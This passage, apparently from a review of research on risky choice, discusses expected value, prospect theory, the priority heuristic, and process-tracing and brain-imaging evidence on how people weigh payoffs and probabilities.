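Bruhin and colleagues found that roughly 80% of people in each of the three data sets departed significantly from linear probability weighting, in the way prospect theory describes. The other 20% weighted probabilities almost linearly and behaved essentially as expected-value maximisers. The model assigned nearly everyone to one of the two types with a probability close to 1.

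Anna Conte, John Hey and Peter Moffatt reached similar shares in 2011 by having participants choose between gambles instead of pricing them. About a fifth of the participants fitted expected utility, and the rest fitted a theory with probability weighting. Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström had found a much more even split in 2009, but their model assigned each choice, rather than each person, to one of the two theories. Someone who weighted probabilities in only some choices therefore counted towards both shares.

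The sharp classification in *Risk and Rationality* is good evidence that people differ and that a sizeable minority stays close to expected value. It doesn't prove that there are exactly two types of people, because a mixture model produces types even if the differences are gradual. It also doesn't show how the 20% arrive at their prices, which they might calculate or reach by adjusting a rough guess by feel.

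### Numeracy and reflection

If the minority do calculate, they should be better than average with numbers. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the three-question test that researchers now usually start with. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. The test is meant to measure whether people stop to check their first answer.

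Frederick compared people who got all three questions right with people who got none right. When offered $500 for sure or a 15% chance of $1 million, 60% of the high scorers took the gamble, compared with 31% of the low scorers. The gamble is worth $150,000 on average, and even a person with logarithmic utility and a total wealth of only $1,000 should take it. High scorers were also less willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss when the gamble was worse on average. Their choices were therefore closer to expected value for both gains and losses, which a general taste for risk would not explain. But high scorers also tended to take more risks for gains when the gamble had the lower expected value, so calculation cannot fully explain their choices either.

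The Cognitive Reflection Test measures two abilities together, since a person needs to distrust the first answer that comes to mind and then calculate the correct one. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated these abilities by looking at wrong answers. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who says the ball costs 10 cents has accepted the intuitive answer, while someone who says 15 cents has rejected it and then miscalculated. Sinayev and Peters concluded that numerical ability, more than reflection, explained why the test predicts decisions.

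People who can calculate expected value may still not use it to choose. In *Who is “Behavioral”?*, Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012) asked 92 final-year students at a high school in Santiago, Chile, to choose between 250 pesos (about 40 cents) and an even chance of a larger prize. The prize was 400, 550, 700, 850 or 1,000 pesos, so the gamble had the higher expected value in every question except the first. Only 11% of the students made all five choices in line with expected value. A student whose maths score was one standard deviation higher was about five percentage points more likely to do so.

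The next year, 81 students answered similar questions and later took a test of the arithmetic involved. For a small payment per correct answer, they circled the larger of 250 and, for example, (650 × ½) + (0 × ½). Only five students made any mistakes. Yet only a third had made every choice between the sure amount and the gamble in line with expected value, and the link with maths scores was weaker than before and no longer statistically significant. Nearly all of these students could have calculated the expected values, so most of the departures occurred because students either didn't think to do the calculation or didn't want to choose by it.

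Benjamin and colleagues then tried to make thinking harder by asking 37 younger students to keep a seven-digit number in mind during some of the questions. This made students less likely to choose by expected value when both options were gambles. When one option was a sure sum, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The sample was small, and the same memory task did not reliably lower scores on a maths quiz, so this is weak evidence that expected-value choices take effort. Skill with numbers is not enough to make people choose by expected value. In a pilot study at Harvard, only 36% of students with a perfect score on the maths section of the SAT did so consistently.

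Later work has cast doubt on the idea that clever people mind risk less. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 62 effects from 30 studies, found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion. It attributes the apparent link to the many tests that record errors as preferences. In the first set of Chilean questions, for example, a student who maximised expected value would take the sure 250 pesos once in five questions. A student who answered by tossing a coin would take it two or three times, and so would look risk averse without having any attitude to risk. Twenty-two of the 92 students gave answers that no consistent attitude could produce, such as accepting a gamble and then refusing the same gamble with a larger prize. When the researchers left such students out, the estimated link between maths scores and risky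 choices tended to shrink.

In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found the same dependence on method in two large data sets. People with better working memory or numeracy described themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk. In tasks that required actual choices, these abilities were uncorrelated with risk tolerance on average, and the results varied widely between tasks. These studies suggest that able people choose by expected value more often largely because they make fewer errors. This still supports the view that people aim at expected value, since making fewer errors brings them closer to it. But it doesn't explain why so many people who can calculate expected value still reliably turn down good gambles.

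### One bet or a hundred

One possible reason is that an average means little to someone who plays only once. The economist Paul Samuelson described the classic example in 1963. Over lunch he offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused, saying he would feel a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, but that he would gladly take a hundred such bets.

Most people can see the appeal of repeating a favourable bet. A single bet on a coin toss might have an expected value of $50 and a 50% chance of a loss. Over a hundred of these bets, the expected value is $5,000, and the player loses money overall only if they win 33 or fewer tosses, which happens about once in 2,300 series.

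Samuelson nevertheless proved that his colleague was inconsistent by the standard of expected utility, if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 bets, whatever the results, he would rather not play the last one, so he prefers a series of 99 to a series of 100. For the same reason he prefers 98 bets to 99, and so on down to none. The risks accumulate, although the colleague seems to have thought that they cancel out. Over 100 bets, the chance of an overall loss falls, but the most he can lose rises from $100 to $10,000 and the standard deviation of his winnings from $150 to $1,500.

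The proof shows that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Rabin's argument about small stakes counts against refusing the single bet, and anyone with logarithmic utility who owns more than $200 should accept it. So accepting the hundred bets looks like the sensible answer, and it is the one that agrees with expected value.

It does not follow that the colleague was maximising expected value when he thought about the long run. Loss aversion produces the same pair of answers. Take a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 and, for simplicity, a straight value function and undistorted probabilities. One bet is then worth

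½ × 200 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5,

and the person refuses it. Two bets can yield $400, $100 or −$200, and together they are worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.25 × 200 = 37.5,

so the person accepts. This works only if the person thinks about the total. Someone who considers each bet by itself, a habit known as narrow bracketing, gets −12.5 every time and refuses them all.

Experiments suggest that people add up outcomes imperfectly. Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that a minority would play an attractive gamble once, but a majority would play it five times. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler showed in 1999 that people accept a long series more readily when they see the probabilities of the possible totals. Alexander Klos, Elke Weber and Martin Weber found in 2005 that people who aren't shown these probabilities overestimate the chance of ending up with a loss. Michael DeKay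 and Tai Gyu Kim found in the same year that repetition makes people more willing to gamble only when they think it makes sense to add the outcomes together. People can add up money won on different tosses, for example, but may not think that a benefit to one patient makes up for harm to another.

The common-ratio problem gives a better test than Samuelson's bet because it involves no losses. In 1987 Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar reported that the usual preference for certainty weakened when people expected to play their chosen gamble repeatedly. A single 80% chance of $4,000 pays nothing one time in five. A hundred plays pay $320,000 on average and almost never less than $280,000, compared with $300,000 from taking a sure $3,000 each time. Many people move towards the higher expected value when the average is close to what they will actually receive. They have some grasp of expected value,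 but may still regard it as a poor guide to a single choice.

### Choosing where to point

Any quick movement might miss, so when people choose where to aim, they also choose a set of probabilities. They make this kind of gamble thousands of times without noticing. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy based an experiment on it in 2003. Participants had well under a second to touch a small circle on a screen. They earned points for touching it and lost points for touching a second circle that overlapped it. A touch in the overlap brought both the reward and the penalty.

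Nobody told participants the probabilities, which depended on the scatter of their own movements. In *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014) illustrate the problem with one original participant's scatter. The table gives the chances of hitting each region from four aim points, and the average score for each aim point when a hit earns 100 points.

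| Aim point | Penalty only | Overlap | Reward only | Average points if the penalty is 100 | Average points if the penalty is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the reward circle | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 84 | 48 |
| Slightly away from the penalty | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 88 | 76 |
| Further away | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 85 | 81 |
| Furthest away | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 63 | 63 |

With the smaller penalty, the second of the four is best. With the larger one, aiming further out earns more on average, even though it misses the target a little more often. Participants shifted their aim in this way, and most earned about as much as a perfect aimer with the same scatter would have. In a follow-up, *Humans Rapidly Estimate Expected Gain in Movement Planning*, the same researchers let people choose between two such arrangements of circles. People preferred the one with the higher expected gain,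 whether they chose by pointing at it or by pressing a key. Trommershäuser and her colleagues contrasted these results with the "grossly sub-optimal" choices in traditional economic experiments.

That contrast is less impressive than it sounds, because pointing studies measure efficiency, while studies of written gambles look for violated axioms. Someone who ignored the smaller penalty and aimed at the centre would earn 84 of a possible 88 points, an efficiency of 95%. A person who gives the usual inconsistent answers to the common-ratio problem has the same efficiency. Jarvstad and colleagues point out that a participant could use the third aim point, which is too cautious, and still pass the standard statistical test for optimal behaviour.

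They also ran two experiments in which people chose between a small target worth 100 points and a larger one worth 50 or 75. A miss cost 25 points. The small target was the better choice if the person's chance of hitting it was more than 60% of their chance of hitting the large one when the large one was worth 50 points, or more than 80% when it was worth 75. Participants did not make the best use of the time available or move as precisely as they could have, although the usual analysis might have classed them as optimal. Whether it did so also depended on how hard the experimenters had made the task.

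A typical written gamble is also presented only once, with stated probabilities and no result, whereas a pointing task gives people hundreds of attempts and immediate feedback. Shih-Wei Wu, Mauricio Delgado and Laurence Maloney removed some of these differences in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task* (2009). According to *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions*, participants first practised hitting a target, which showed how widely their movements scattered. The experimenters could then match a target to any written gamble. If a gamble offered an 80% chance of $36, the target paid $36 and was large enough for that person to hit 80% of the time.

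The same people chose between gambles in both forms. Many pairs came from common-ratio ladders, in which Wu and colleagues always gave the two options equal expected values. One ladder started with a 96% chance of $30 against an 80% chance of $36 and ended with a 24% chance of $30 against a 20% chance of $36. A strict expected-value maximiser would be indifferent at every rung, so any regular preference had to come from how the person treated payoffs or probabilities. Other pairs varied the prizes and probabilities separately, so the researchers could estimate a value function and a weighting function for each person.

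The value functions did not differ systematically between the two tasks, but the weighting functions did. With written gambles, people behaved as prospect theory predicts, giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With pointing movements, they did the opposite, which made them more willing to take risks. This distortion is hard to reconcile with both the idea that the mind has a single weighting function and the claim that movement planning simply maximises expected gain. Research from the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert's group, summarised in Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning*, also found that people take account of both the expected cost of a movement and how variable that cost is.

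Some of the reversal may come from people's beliefs about their chances. A written gamble states its probability, but a person choosing between targets has to judge their own accuracy. We can't tell from a fitted probability weight whether the person misjudged the chance or judged it correctly but gave it too much or too little weight. Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good*, found the same confusion of belief with weighting behind another well-known difference, between gambles that people read about and gambles that they learn from experience. They also compared pointing, mental arithmetic and written gambles on a common measure, and found that people did about equally well at all three, and better than the classic experiments would suggest. They could predict a choice better from who was making it than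 from the type of task.

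## Do people multiply payoffs by probabilities, or use simpler rules?

A person can price gambles almost exactly by expected value without multiplying anything, and prospect theory can fit the choices of someone who has never weighted a probability. Choices alone therefore don't show how people get from reading a gamble to deciding. Psychologists have tried to find out by testing rival sets of mental steps against people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, as well as their choices. Choices can test the as-if claim that people behave like maximisers, but the stronger claim that they carry out the calculation also needs evidence about the steps.

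### The priority heuristic

Much of this research concerns a single rule, the priority heuristic. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, designed it to explain risky choice without any multiplying or adding. Faced with two gambles that each have two possible gains, a person who follows the rule goes through these steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum and stop.
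2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble whose minimum is less likely and stop.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

In step 1, the person rounds the tenth to the nearest "prominent number" (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on). The steps for losses are the same, except that the person prefers smaller losses and a higher probability of the smallest loss. When gambles have more than two outcomes, the probability of the maximum gain is a fourth comparison.

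In the common-ratio problem, the first choice is between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The minimum gains are $3,000 and nothing. A tenth of $4,000 is $400, which rounds to $500. The minimum gains differ by far more than that, so the person takes the sure $3,000 without considering the 80%. The second choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Both minimum gains are now zero, so the person compares the chances of getting nothing, which are 75% and 80%. These differ by only five points, so the person chooses the gamble with the larger prize, $4,000. Both choices match the majority's.

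The rule also predicts the usual answers to Allais's original problem, whereas prospect theory with the 1992 parameters does not. It favours a sure $1 million over a gamble that might pay nothing, because the $1 million difference between their worst outcomes is more than a tenth of the top prize of $5 million. When both gambles might pay nothing, the chances of getting nothing, 89% and 90%, are too close to settle the choice, so the rule favours the gamble with the $5 million prize.

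Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of the steps partly on earlier research and partly on an experiment with 41 students in Linz. One question offered a 50% chance of €500 or a 10% chance of €2,500. Both gambles had a minimum gain of zero, and 88% of the students chose the 50% chance of €500. Over four such questions, an average of 81% preferred the gamble with the lower chance of winning nothing, so the researchers decided that comparing those chances comes before comparing the maximum gains. They set the threshold at a tenth because people count in tens, and described it as a crude first estimate.

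The threshold makes the rule's version of the fourfold pattern rather rigid. Someone following the rule would choose a 5% chance of $100 over a sure $5, because that comparison reaches the last step, but would take a sure $95 over a 95% chance of $100, because that one stops at the first step. Apart from rounding, a person offered either a chance at a single prize or its expected value for certain will gamble when the chance of winning is below 10% and play safe otherwise. Under prospect theory with its 1992 parameters, the switch comes at about 24%. The students whose data produced those parameters gave a median price of $9 for a 10% chance of $50, so most of them would presumably have preferred that gamble to a sure $5, whereas the heuristic predicts that they would take the $5.

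### Predicting majority choices

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies. They compared it with ten older heuristics and with three theories that weight payoffs and add them up, including cumulative prospect theory. For the three theories, the researchers used parameters estimated from other sets of problems, because parameters fitted to the same choices partly capture chance features of the data. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each approach correctly predicted the option most people chose.

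| Problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, parameters from other studies | Prospect theory, fitted to these problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article | 100 | 64 | not available |
| 90 pairs of five-outcome gambles | 87 | 73 | 87 |
| 56 derived from the 1992 certainty equivalents | 89 | 79 | 91 |
| 100 randomly generated pairs | 85 | 82 | 99 |

Over all 260 problems, the heuristic scored 87% and prospect theory 77%. Most of the older heuristics did no better than chance. For example, minimax, the rule of always choosing the gamble whose worst outcome is better, scored 49%.

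This is an impressive result for a rule with no adjustable parameters, and it shows that a theory can produce the classic violations of expected utility without weighting probabilities. But the comparison puts prospect theory at a disadvantage, because parameters estimated from one group of people and one range of payoffs may not suit another. The heuristic's designers also already knew the classic results. Finally, a rule can predict what most people choose without describing many individuals well.

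The heuristic predicts choices poorly when one gamble is much better than the other. One of the random pairs offered a 74% chance of 88 points or an 86% chance of 19 points. The chances of winning nothing are 26% and 14%, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the 19 points, although the expected values are about 65 and 16. Most people chose the 88. In a separate set of 450 problems, the heuristic was more accurate than every rival by at least 16 percentage points when the expected values were nearly equal. When the higher expected value was on average nearly six times the lower, it was right only slightly more than half the time. The rule of choosing the higher expected value predicted these easy choices at least as well as the more complex theories did.

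Brandstätter and colleagues therefore restricted the heuristic to difficult choices, in which the higher expected value is less than about twice the lower. But people who don't calculate expected values would need another way to tell which choices are difficult. The researchers suggested that people first look over the gambles for a decisive advantage and use the heuristic only if they find none.

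### Tests designed to separate the theories

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, ran three studies that included problems for which the priority heuristic and prospect theory predicted different choices. The heuristic predicted choices accurately when prospect theory made the same prediction, and very poorly when it did not. Decision times and patterns of information search also fitted prospect theory better. Glöckner and Betsch concluded that earlier researchers may have found support for the heuristic because they used problems for which both theories predicted the same choices.

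*New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* (Birnbaum, 2008) reports choices that contradict the heuristic more directly. Birnbaum asked 167 students to choose between a risky gamble that paid $100 or $5 and a safer one that paid $50 or $20. Both gambles had the same chance of the higher payoff, which varied from 90% to 10% between questions. The minimum gains differ by $15, more than a tenth of the $100 maximum, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the safer gamble every time.

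| Chance of the higher payoff | Expected value, risky gamble | Expected value, safer gamble | Estimated share preferring the safer gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90.50 | $47 | 24% |
| 70% | $71.50 | $41 | 41% |
| 50% | $52.50 | $35 | 66% |
| 30% | $33.50 | $29 | 83% |
| 10% | $14.50 | $23 | 87% |

The students took account of the probability, even though it was the same for both gambles. A rule that compares one feature at a time and ignores features on which the gambles are equal cannot explain this, whatever its thresholds. The ratio of the expected values is also below two in every row, so these choices count as difficult. But the students did not follow expected value either, since it favours the risky gamble in all but the last row. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters makes the same five predictions as expected value, though other parameters would change where the predicted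 choice switches from one gamble to the other.

The results of another part of the experiment fit neither theory well. Students chose whether to draw a ticket from urn S or urn R, and then chose between two altered versions of the urns. Each urn held 100 tickets.

| Urn | Tickets |
|---|---|
| S | 80 win $66, 10 win $8, 10 win $7 |
| R | 60 win $92, 10 win $90, 30 win $7 |
| Altered S | 70 win $66, 10 win $63, 20 win $7 |
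| Altered R | 70 win $92, 20 win $8, 10 win $7 |

The changes make S worse and R better, so expected value, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory all imply that anyone who prefers R to S should also prefer the altered R to the altered S. Yet Birnbaum estimated that, after allowing for careless answers, 62% of the students preferred R in the first choice and the altered S in the second. The priority heuristic predicts the opposite choice both times. It matched the majority in only one of eight choices of this kind.

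Birnbaum explains the reversal with a model in which each line in a gamble's description attracts some of the chooser's attention. R lists its high prizes on two lines and the altered R lists them on one, so the altered version seems less attractive although it is better. The model still takes a weighted average of payoffs, so prospect theory can fail even if people do average. Evidence against the priority heuristic is therefore not enough to establish prospect theory.

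Fiedler (2010) varied the priority heuristic's three comparisons independently and found no support for it. Differences in the probability of the worst outcome affected people's choices even when the worst outcomes differed enough to end the search under the heuristic. Birnbaum (2010) found that people systematically violated three properties shared by the wider family of rules that compare options one feature at a time, using a threshold.

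In their rejoinder, *Postscript*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that critics misunderstand their claim. They say people have a toolbox of heuristics, each for a limited range of problems, so no single heuristic should explain every choice. They also object that theories with several free parameters can fit almost anything. Birnbaum replies that nobody can refute a toolbox if its defenders may add a new tool after each failure. His argument is stronger until the theory specifies in advance which problems call for which rule. People may plausibly switch between rules, but that idea needs evidence other than the choices that suggested the rules.

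### Looking at payoffs and probabilities

People who calculate expected value should look at information in a different order from people who compare gambles feature by feature. A person who multiplies each payoff by its probability should look back and forth between the two within a gamble. A person who follows the priority heuristic should look from one gamble's minimum gain to the other's, and perhaps never return to the maximum gains. Researchers often test this with Mouselab, a computer program that hides each payoff and probability behind a box until the participant opens it.

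Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, used such records to test the heuristic's predictions. Of 28 tests, 11 matched the predictions, three showed a significant difference in the opposite direction and 14 showed no significant difference. The researchers gave most weight to one of the failed predictions, because people often moved between a payoff and its probability, as they would if they were combining them.

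In their rejoinder, Brandstätter and colleagues calculate that someone who works through two gambles one after the other makes four moves between a payoff and its probability for every move between the gambles, a ratio of 4. Someone who compares the gambles feature by feature has a ratio of 0.5. If half the participants use each method, the average is 2.25. A ratio slightly above 1 therefore does not show that most people calculate.

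The three researchers who proposed the heuristic then ran a more detailed test with Thorsten Pachur. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013), they gave 40 students in Berlin 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values. They assumed that everyone first reads all eight boxes once, and worked out which moves between boxes should follow under each account.

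| Move | Priority heuristic | Multiplying and adding | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a payoff and its own probability | 42–50% | 57% | 35–38% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 17–19% |
| To the matching box of the other gamble | 25–33% | 14% | 23–26% |

The ranges cover problems in which the heuristic needs one, two or three comparisons. The observed percentages were closer to the heuristic's predictions in all nine cases. But about a fifth of the moves were of kinds that neither account predicts, and the two accounts make similar predictions because the initial reading makes up at least half of the predicted moves.

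Counts of how often people opened each box were less favourable to the heuristic. If people were using it, they should have opened more boxes when it needed more comparisons, but the average fell slightly, from 13.2 to 11.9. They also looked at the maximum payoffs a little more often than the minimum ones, although the heuristic starts with the minimum. The counts did not fit multiplying and adding well either, because that implies equal attention to payoffs and probabilities, and people looked at payoffs more. The data supported the heuristic on three of ten specific predictions about box openings, multiplying and adding on two, and neither on five.

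Individuals in the same experiment often differed from the majority. The heuristic predicted 87% of majority choices but only 63% of individual choices, and prospect theory predicted 59% of individual choices. In a second experiment, participants seemed to rely more on the heuristic when expected values were close, and to weigh payoffs against probabilities more when one gamble was clearly better. This fits the idea that people switch strategies, though it leaves much of their search unexplained.

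### Eye movements with and without calculation

Opening boxes with a mouse is slow and may change how people think. Eye trackers let people read normally, but researchers still need to know what eye movements look like when someone is calculating. In 2013 Yin Su and colleagues recorded people's eye movements during what *A Scanpath Analysis of the Risky Decision‐Making Process* calls a proportion task, in which the natural way to reach an answer is to multiply and add. They then compared these with the same people's eye movements when choosing between gambles.

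Pachur and colleagues report that people who were calculating looked at all the information about equally often, whereas people who were choosing freely showed a very different pattern, more like that of someone using a heuristic. Zhang et al. (2024) report that eye movements were more like those seen during calculation in people facing a gamble that would be played 100 times than in people who would play it only once.

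Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *When expectation-maximization-based theories work or do not work*, extended the comparison to decisions made on behalf of others. Theories based on maximising an expectation described choices well when people decided for everyone, or for themselves in a gamble they would play many times, but poorly when people made a single choice for themselves. This suggests that repeated bets, as in Samuelson's example, are more appealing partly because people think about them differently. People can calculate an average when they see a use for it, but mostly don't for a single gamble.

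Even if people's choices don't match deliberate calculation, they may still multiply payoffs by probabilities intuitively, much as one can judge the area of a rectangle without measuring its sides. When researchers fitted models to eye movements, choices and response times together, models in which people evaluate each gamble as a whole clearly outperformed models in which they compare the gambles feature by feature. Payoffs and probabilities interact multiplicatively in the more successful models, but people don't have to do explicit arithmetic.

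Looking may influence a choice as well as reveal how a person makes it. Wang and Liu (2021) controlled how long participants looked at each option and found that both expected value and gaze duration affected what they chose. If someone looks longer at a large prize and then takes the gamble, the prize may have seemed important from the start, or looking at it may have made it seem important.

Response times are similarly ambiguous. In an experiment with 121 students, Brandstätter and colleagues found that people took a median of 9.3 seconds when the heuristic needed one comparison and 10.1 seconds when it needed three. For gambles with five outcomes, the times were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. The heuristic predicts these delays, but the minimum gains and their probabilities are also similar in problems that need three comparisons, and people may find it harder to choose between similar gambles.

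### Thinking aloud

Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, asked people to say what they were thinking as they chose, and also measured their working memory, numeracy and tendency to answer on impulse. People with higher cognitive ability made more choices that agreed with expected value, but they rarely calculated it. They mentioned a greater number of simple considerations than other people did, such as how much larger one prize was than another, or restated a probability in terms of the opposite outcome, so that a 90% chance of winning became a 10% chance of getting nothing.

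Considering a gamble from more angles may help to explain why more numerate people choose the option with the higher expected value more often. If so, their choices support the claim that people behave roughly as if they maximised expected value, even though how they describe their reasoning is evidence against their doing the arithmetic.

Spoken reports capture only what people notice and can put into words. It is easier to say "this one has the bigger prize" than to describe a vague sense that one gamble is worth more. Brandstätter and colleagues point out that spoken reports systematically show more feature-by-feature comparison than eye tracking, which in turn shows more than Mouselab. In one 1983 study, about half of the eye-movement patterns showed such comparisons, against more than two thirds of the spoken reports. Relying on only one method would therefore bias estimates of how common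 these comparisons are.

### Fitting prospect theory to simple rules

Because prospect theory fits many people's choices with a curved weighting function, it is tempting to conclude that those people distort probabilities in their heads. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, tested this inference on artificial choosers whose mental steps they knew exactly. They programmed a computer to choose between gambles by one of five heuristics and then fitted prospect theory to its choices, as if a person had made them. The five were

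- minimax, which takes the gamble with the better worst outcome,
- maximax, which takes the gamble with the better best outcome,
- the priority heuristic,
- the least-likely heuristic, which takes the gamble whose worst outcome is less probable, and
- the most-likely heuristic, which takes the gamble whose most probable outcome is better.

The researchers built three sets of 180 randomly constructed problems, each a choice between two gambles with similar expected values. The gambles had two, three or five outcomes. Prospect theory reproduced between 57% and 95% of each heuristic's choices, and usually more than 70%. It best reproduced the choices of minimax and maximax, which ignore probabilities, even though multiplying by a probability weight is central to the theory.

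The fitted weighting functions for minimax and maximax were strongly curved. A minimax chooser prefers a sure $5 to either a 10% or a 90% chance of $100. In prospect theory's terms, raising the chance from 10% to 90% appears to add little weight, so the fitted curve is nearly flat between those points. A researcher could correctly report that this chooser is insensitive to probability, but not that the chooser overweights small probabilities, because the chooser never weighted probabilities at all.

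The value function can mislead in the same way. The least-likely heuristic uses payoffs only to identify each gamble's worst outcome, then decides by that outcome's probability. Yet fitting prospect theory to its choices produced a sharply curved value function, which usually suggests that each additional dollar means less to the chooser. Minimax choices in two-outcome gambles also appeared loss-averse, because the worst outcome of a gamble that mixes gains and losses is a loss.

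These simulations do not show that people use the five heuristics, and Pachur and colleagues do not claim that any of them is a full account of risky choice. They see the fitted parameters as a way to detect heuristics, since each heuristic produces a different profile of parameter values. But a profile can only suggest a heuristic, because a person who actually weighted probabilities in the fitted way would make mostly the same choices. Moscati's description of heuristics as as-if models also applies to these five, which may predict choices well but still misdescribe the steps people take.

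### Value signals in the brain

If people compute expected values, their brain activity might track them. In 2007 Philippe Tobler and colleagues showed people symbols that stood for different sums of money and different chances of receiving them. Brain scans showed that activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward, rose with expected value, whether a high expected value came from a large payoff or a high probability. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in the striatum and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, consistently rose with how much people valued what they were offered or received.

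Many neuroscientists take such signals as evidence that the brain assigns each option a value on a common scale and then picks the highest. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the evidence does not establish this. A signal that rises with value may reflect something else that rises with it, such as attention, excitement or readiness to act. They also pointed out that heuristics can produce orderly choices without assigning values to options, and that people and animals can learn what to do in a situation without first learning what each option is worth.

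Tobler's result rules out the simplest of these alternatives, a signal that tracks only the payoff or only the probability, but the signal could still reflect how much attention an attractive offer receives. Even a signal that combined payoff and probability might not affect the decision. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the signal, observe a matching change in choice, and show that the change did not work through attention or some other route. Brain scans therefore make it plausible that people combine payoffs with probabilities without conscious arithmetic, but they do not yet show that people choose by comparing the combined values.

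## Can simplified thinking be the best use of limited time and effort?

People mostly choose between gambles without working out expected values. This is a shortcoming only if the calculation would gain them more than they could get by using the time and effort another way. Suppose that calculating two expected values takes a minute and leads to choices worth 30 cents more, on average, than a quick guess. Someone who could earn 50 cents in that minute does better to guess. Resource rationality applies the same comparison to every way of deciding, including the many between a guess and a full calculation.

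### A formal definition

A strategy h is a complete set of instructions for what to think about, when to stop and what to choose. The resource-rational strategy is the h with the highest value of

E[reward | h] − E[cost of computation | h].

Both terms are measured in units of utility and averaged over all the problems a person meets in some environment, so the best strategy may still give a bad answer to a particular problem. If thinking took no time or effort, the second term would be zero and the best strategy would be to maximise expected utility.

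Researchers can't derive predictions from the definition until they specify which mental operations people can perform, how much time and effort each one takes, and which problems people face. Utility-weighted sampling, one model of risky choice, limits how many outcomes a person can imagine before choosing, while another model limits how many payoffs a person can look at.

### Imagining a few outcomes

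Most decisions outside the laboratory have too many possible outcomes for anyone to consider them all. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, suppose that people choose by imagining a handful of outcomes, called samples. If people imagined each outcome as often as it would really occur, five samples of a 1% chance of $100 would miss the prize 95% of the time (0.99⁵ = 0.95), and the gamble would then look worthless.

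Simplified thinking does more harm when it misses a rare disaster. In Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, a player who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 of them to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, a person would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of thinking of it.

Lieder and colleagues propose that people instead imagine outcomes in proportion to how much they matter:

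q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)|.

Here q(o) is how often the person imagines outcome o, p(o) is its real probability, and Δu(o) is how much better or worse off the person would be with one option than with the other if o happened. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a gambler chooses between a 1% chance of $100 and a sure $1, and utility equals money. Winning leaves the gambler $99 better off than the sure option, and 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. Not winning leaves the gambler $1 worse off, and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If the gambler imagines outcomes in proportion to these products, which are equal, half of the imagined outcomes are wins on average. A gambler who imagines five outcomes this way will miss the prize only 3% of the time.

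Someone who imagines the prize this often must also give it less weight, or the gamble would look far too good. The correction divides the weight of each imagined outcome by the size of its utility difference between the two options. The sizes then cancel, so the person can simply count how many imagined outcomes favour the gamble and how many favour the sure amount.

Lieder and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble is clearly better, since it is worth $9 on average. Under their rule, a person imagines winning 84% of the time. Someone who imagines two outcomes and settles ties with a coin flip therefore takes the gamble 84% of the time. Someone who averaged two outcomes sampled at their true probabilities would take it only if at least one was a win, which happens 19% of the time.

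The rule also causes mistakes that fair sampling would avoid. For example, a sure $2 is better than a 1% chance of $100. With five samples, a person takes the $2 about 79% of the time under the rule and 95% of the time with fair samples. But choosing the gamble here costs only $1 on average, whereas refusing the $99 gamble costs $8. In these examples, the rule prevents the larger loss but makes the smaller one more common.

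### Bias and variance

The formal argument for the rule concerns the error in a person's estimate of how much better one option is than the other. The average squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter. Estimates from fair samples have no bias, but their variance can be very large. The 1% chance of $100 and the sure $1 have the same expected value, yet the difference estimated from five fair samples is −$1 if none is a win and at least $19 otherwise.

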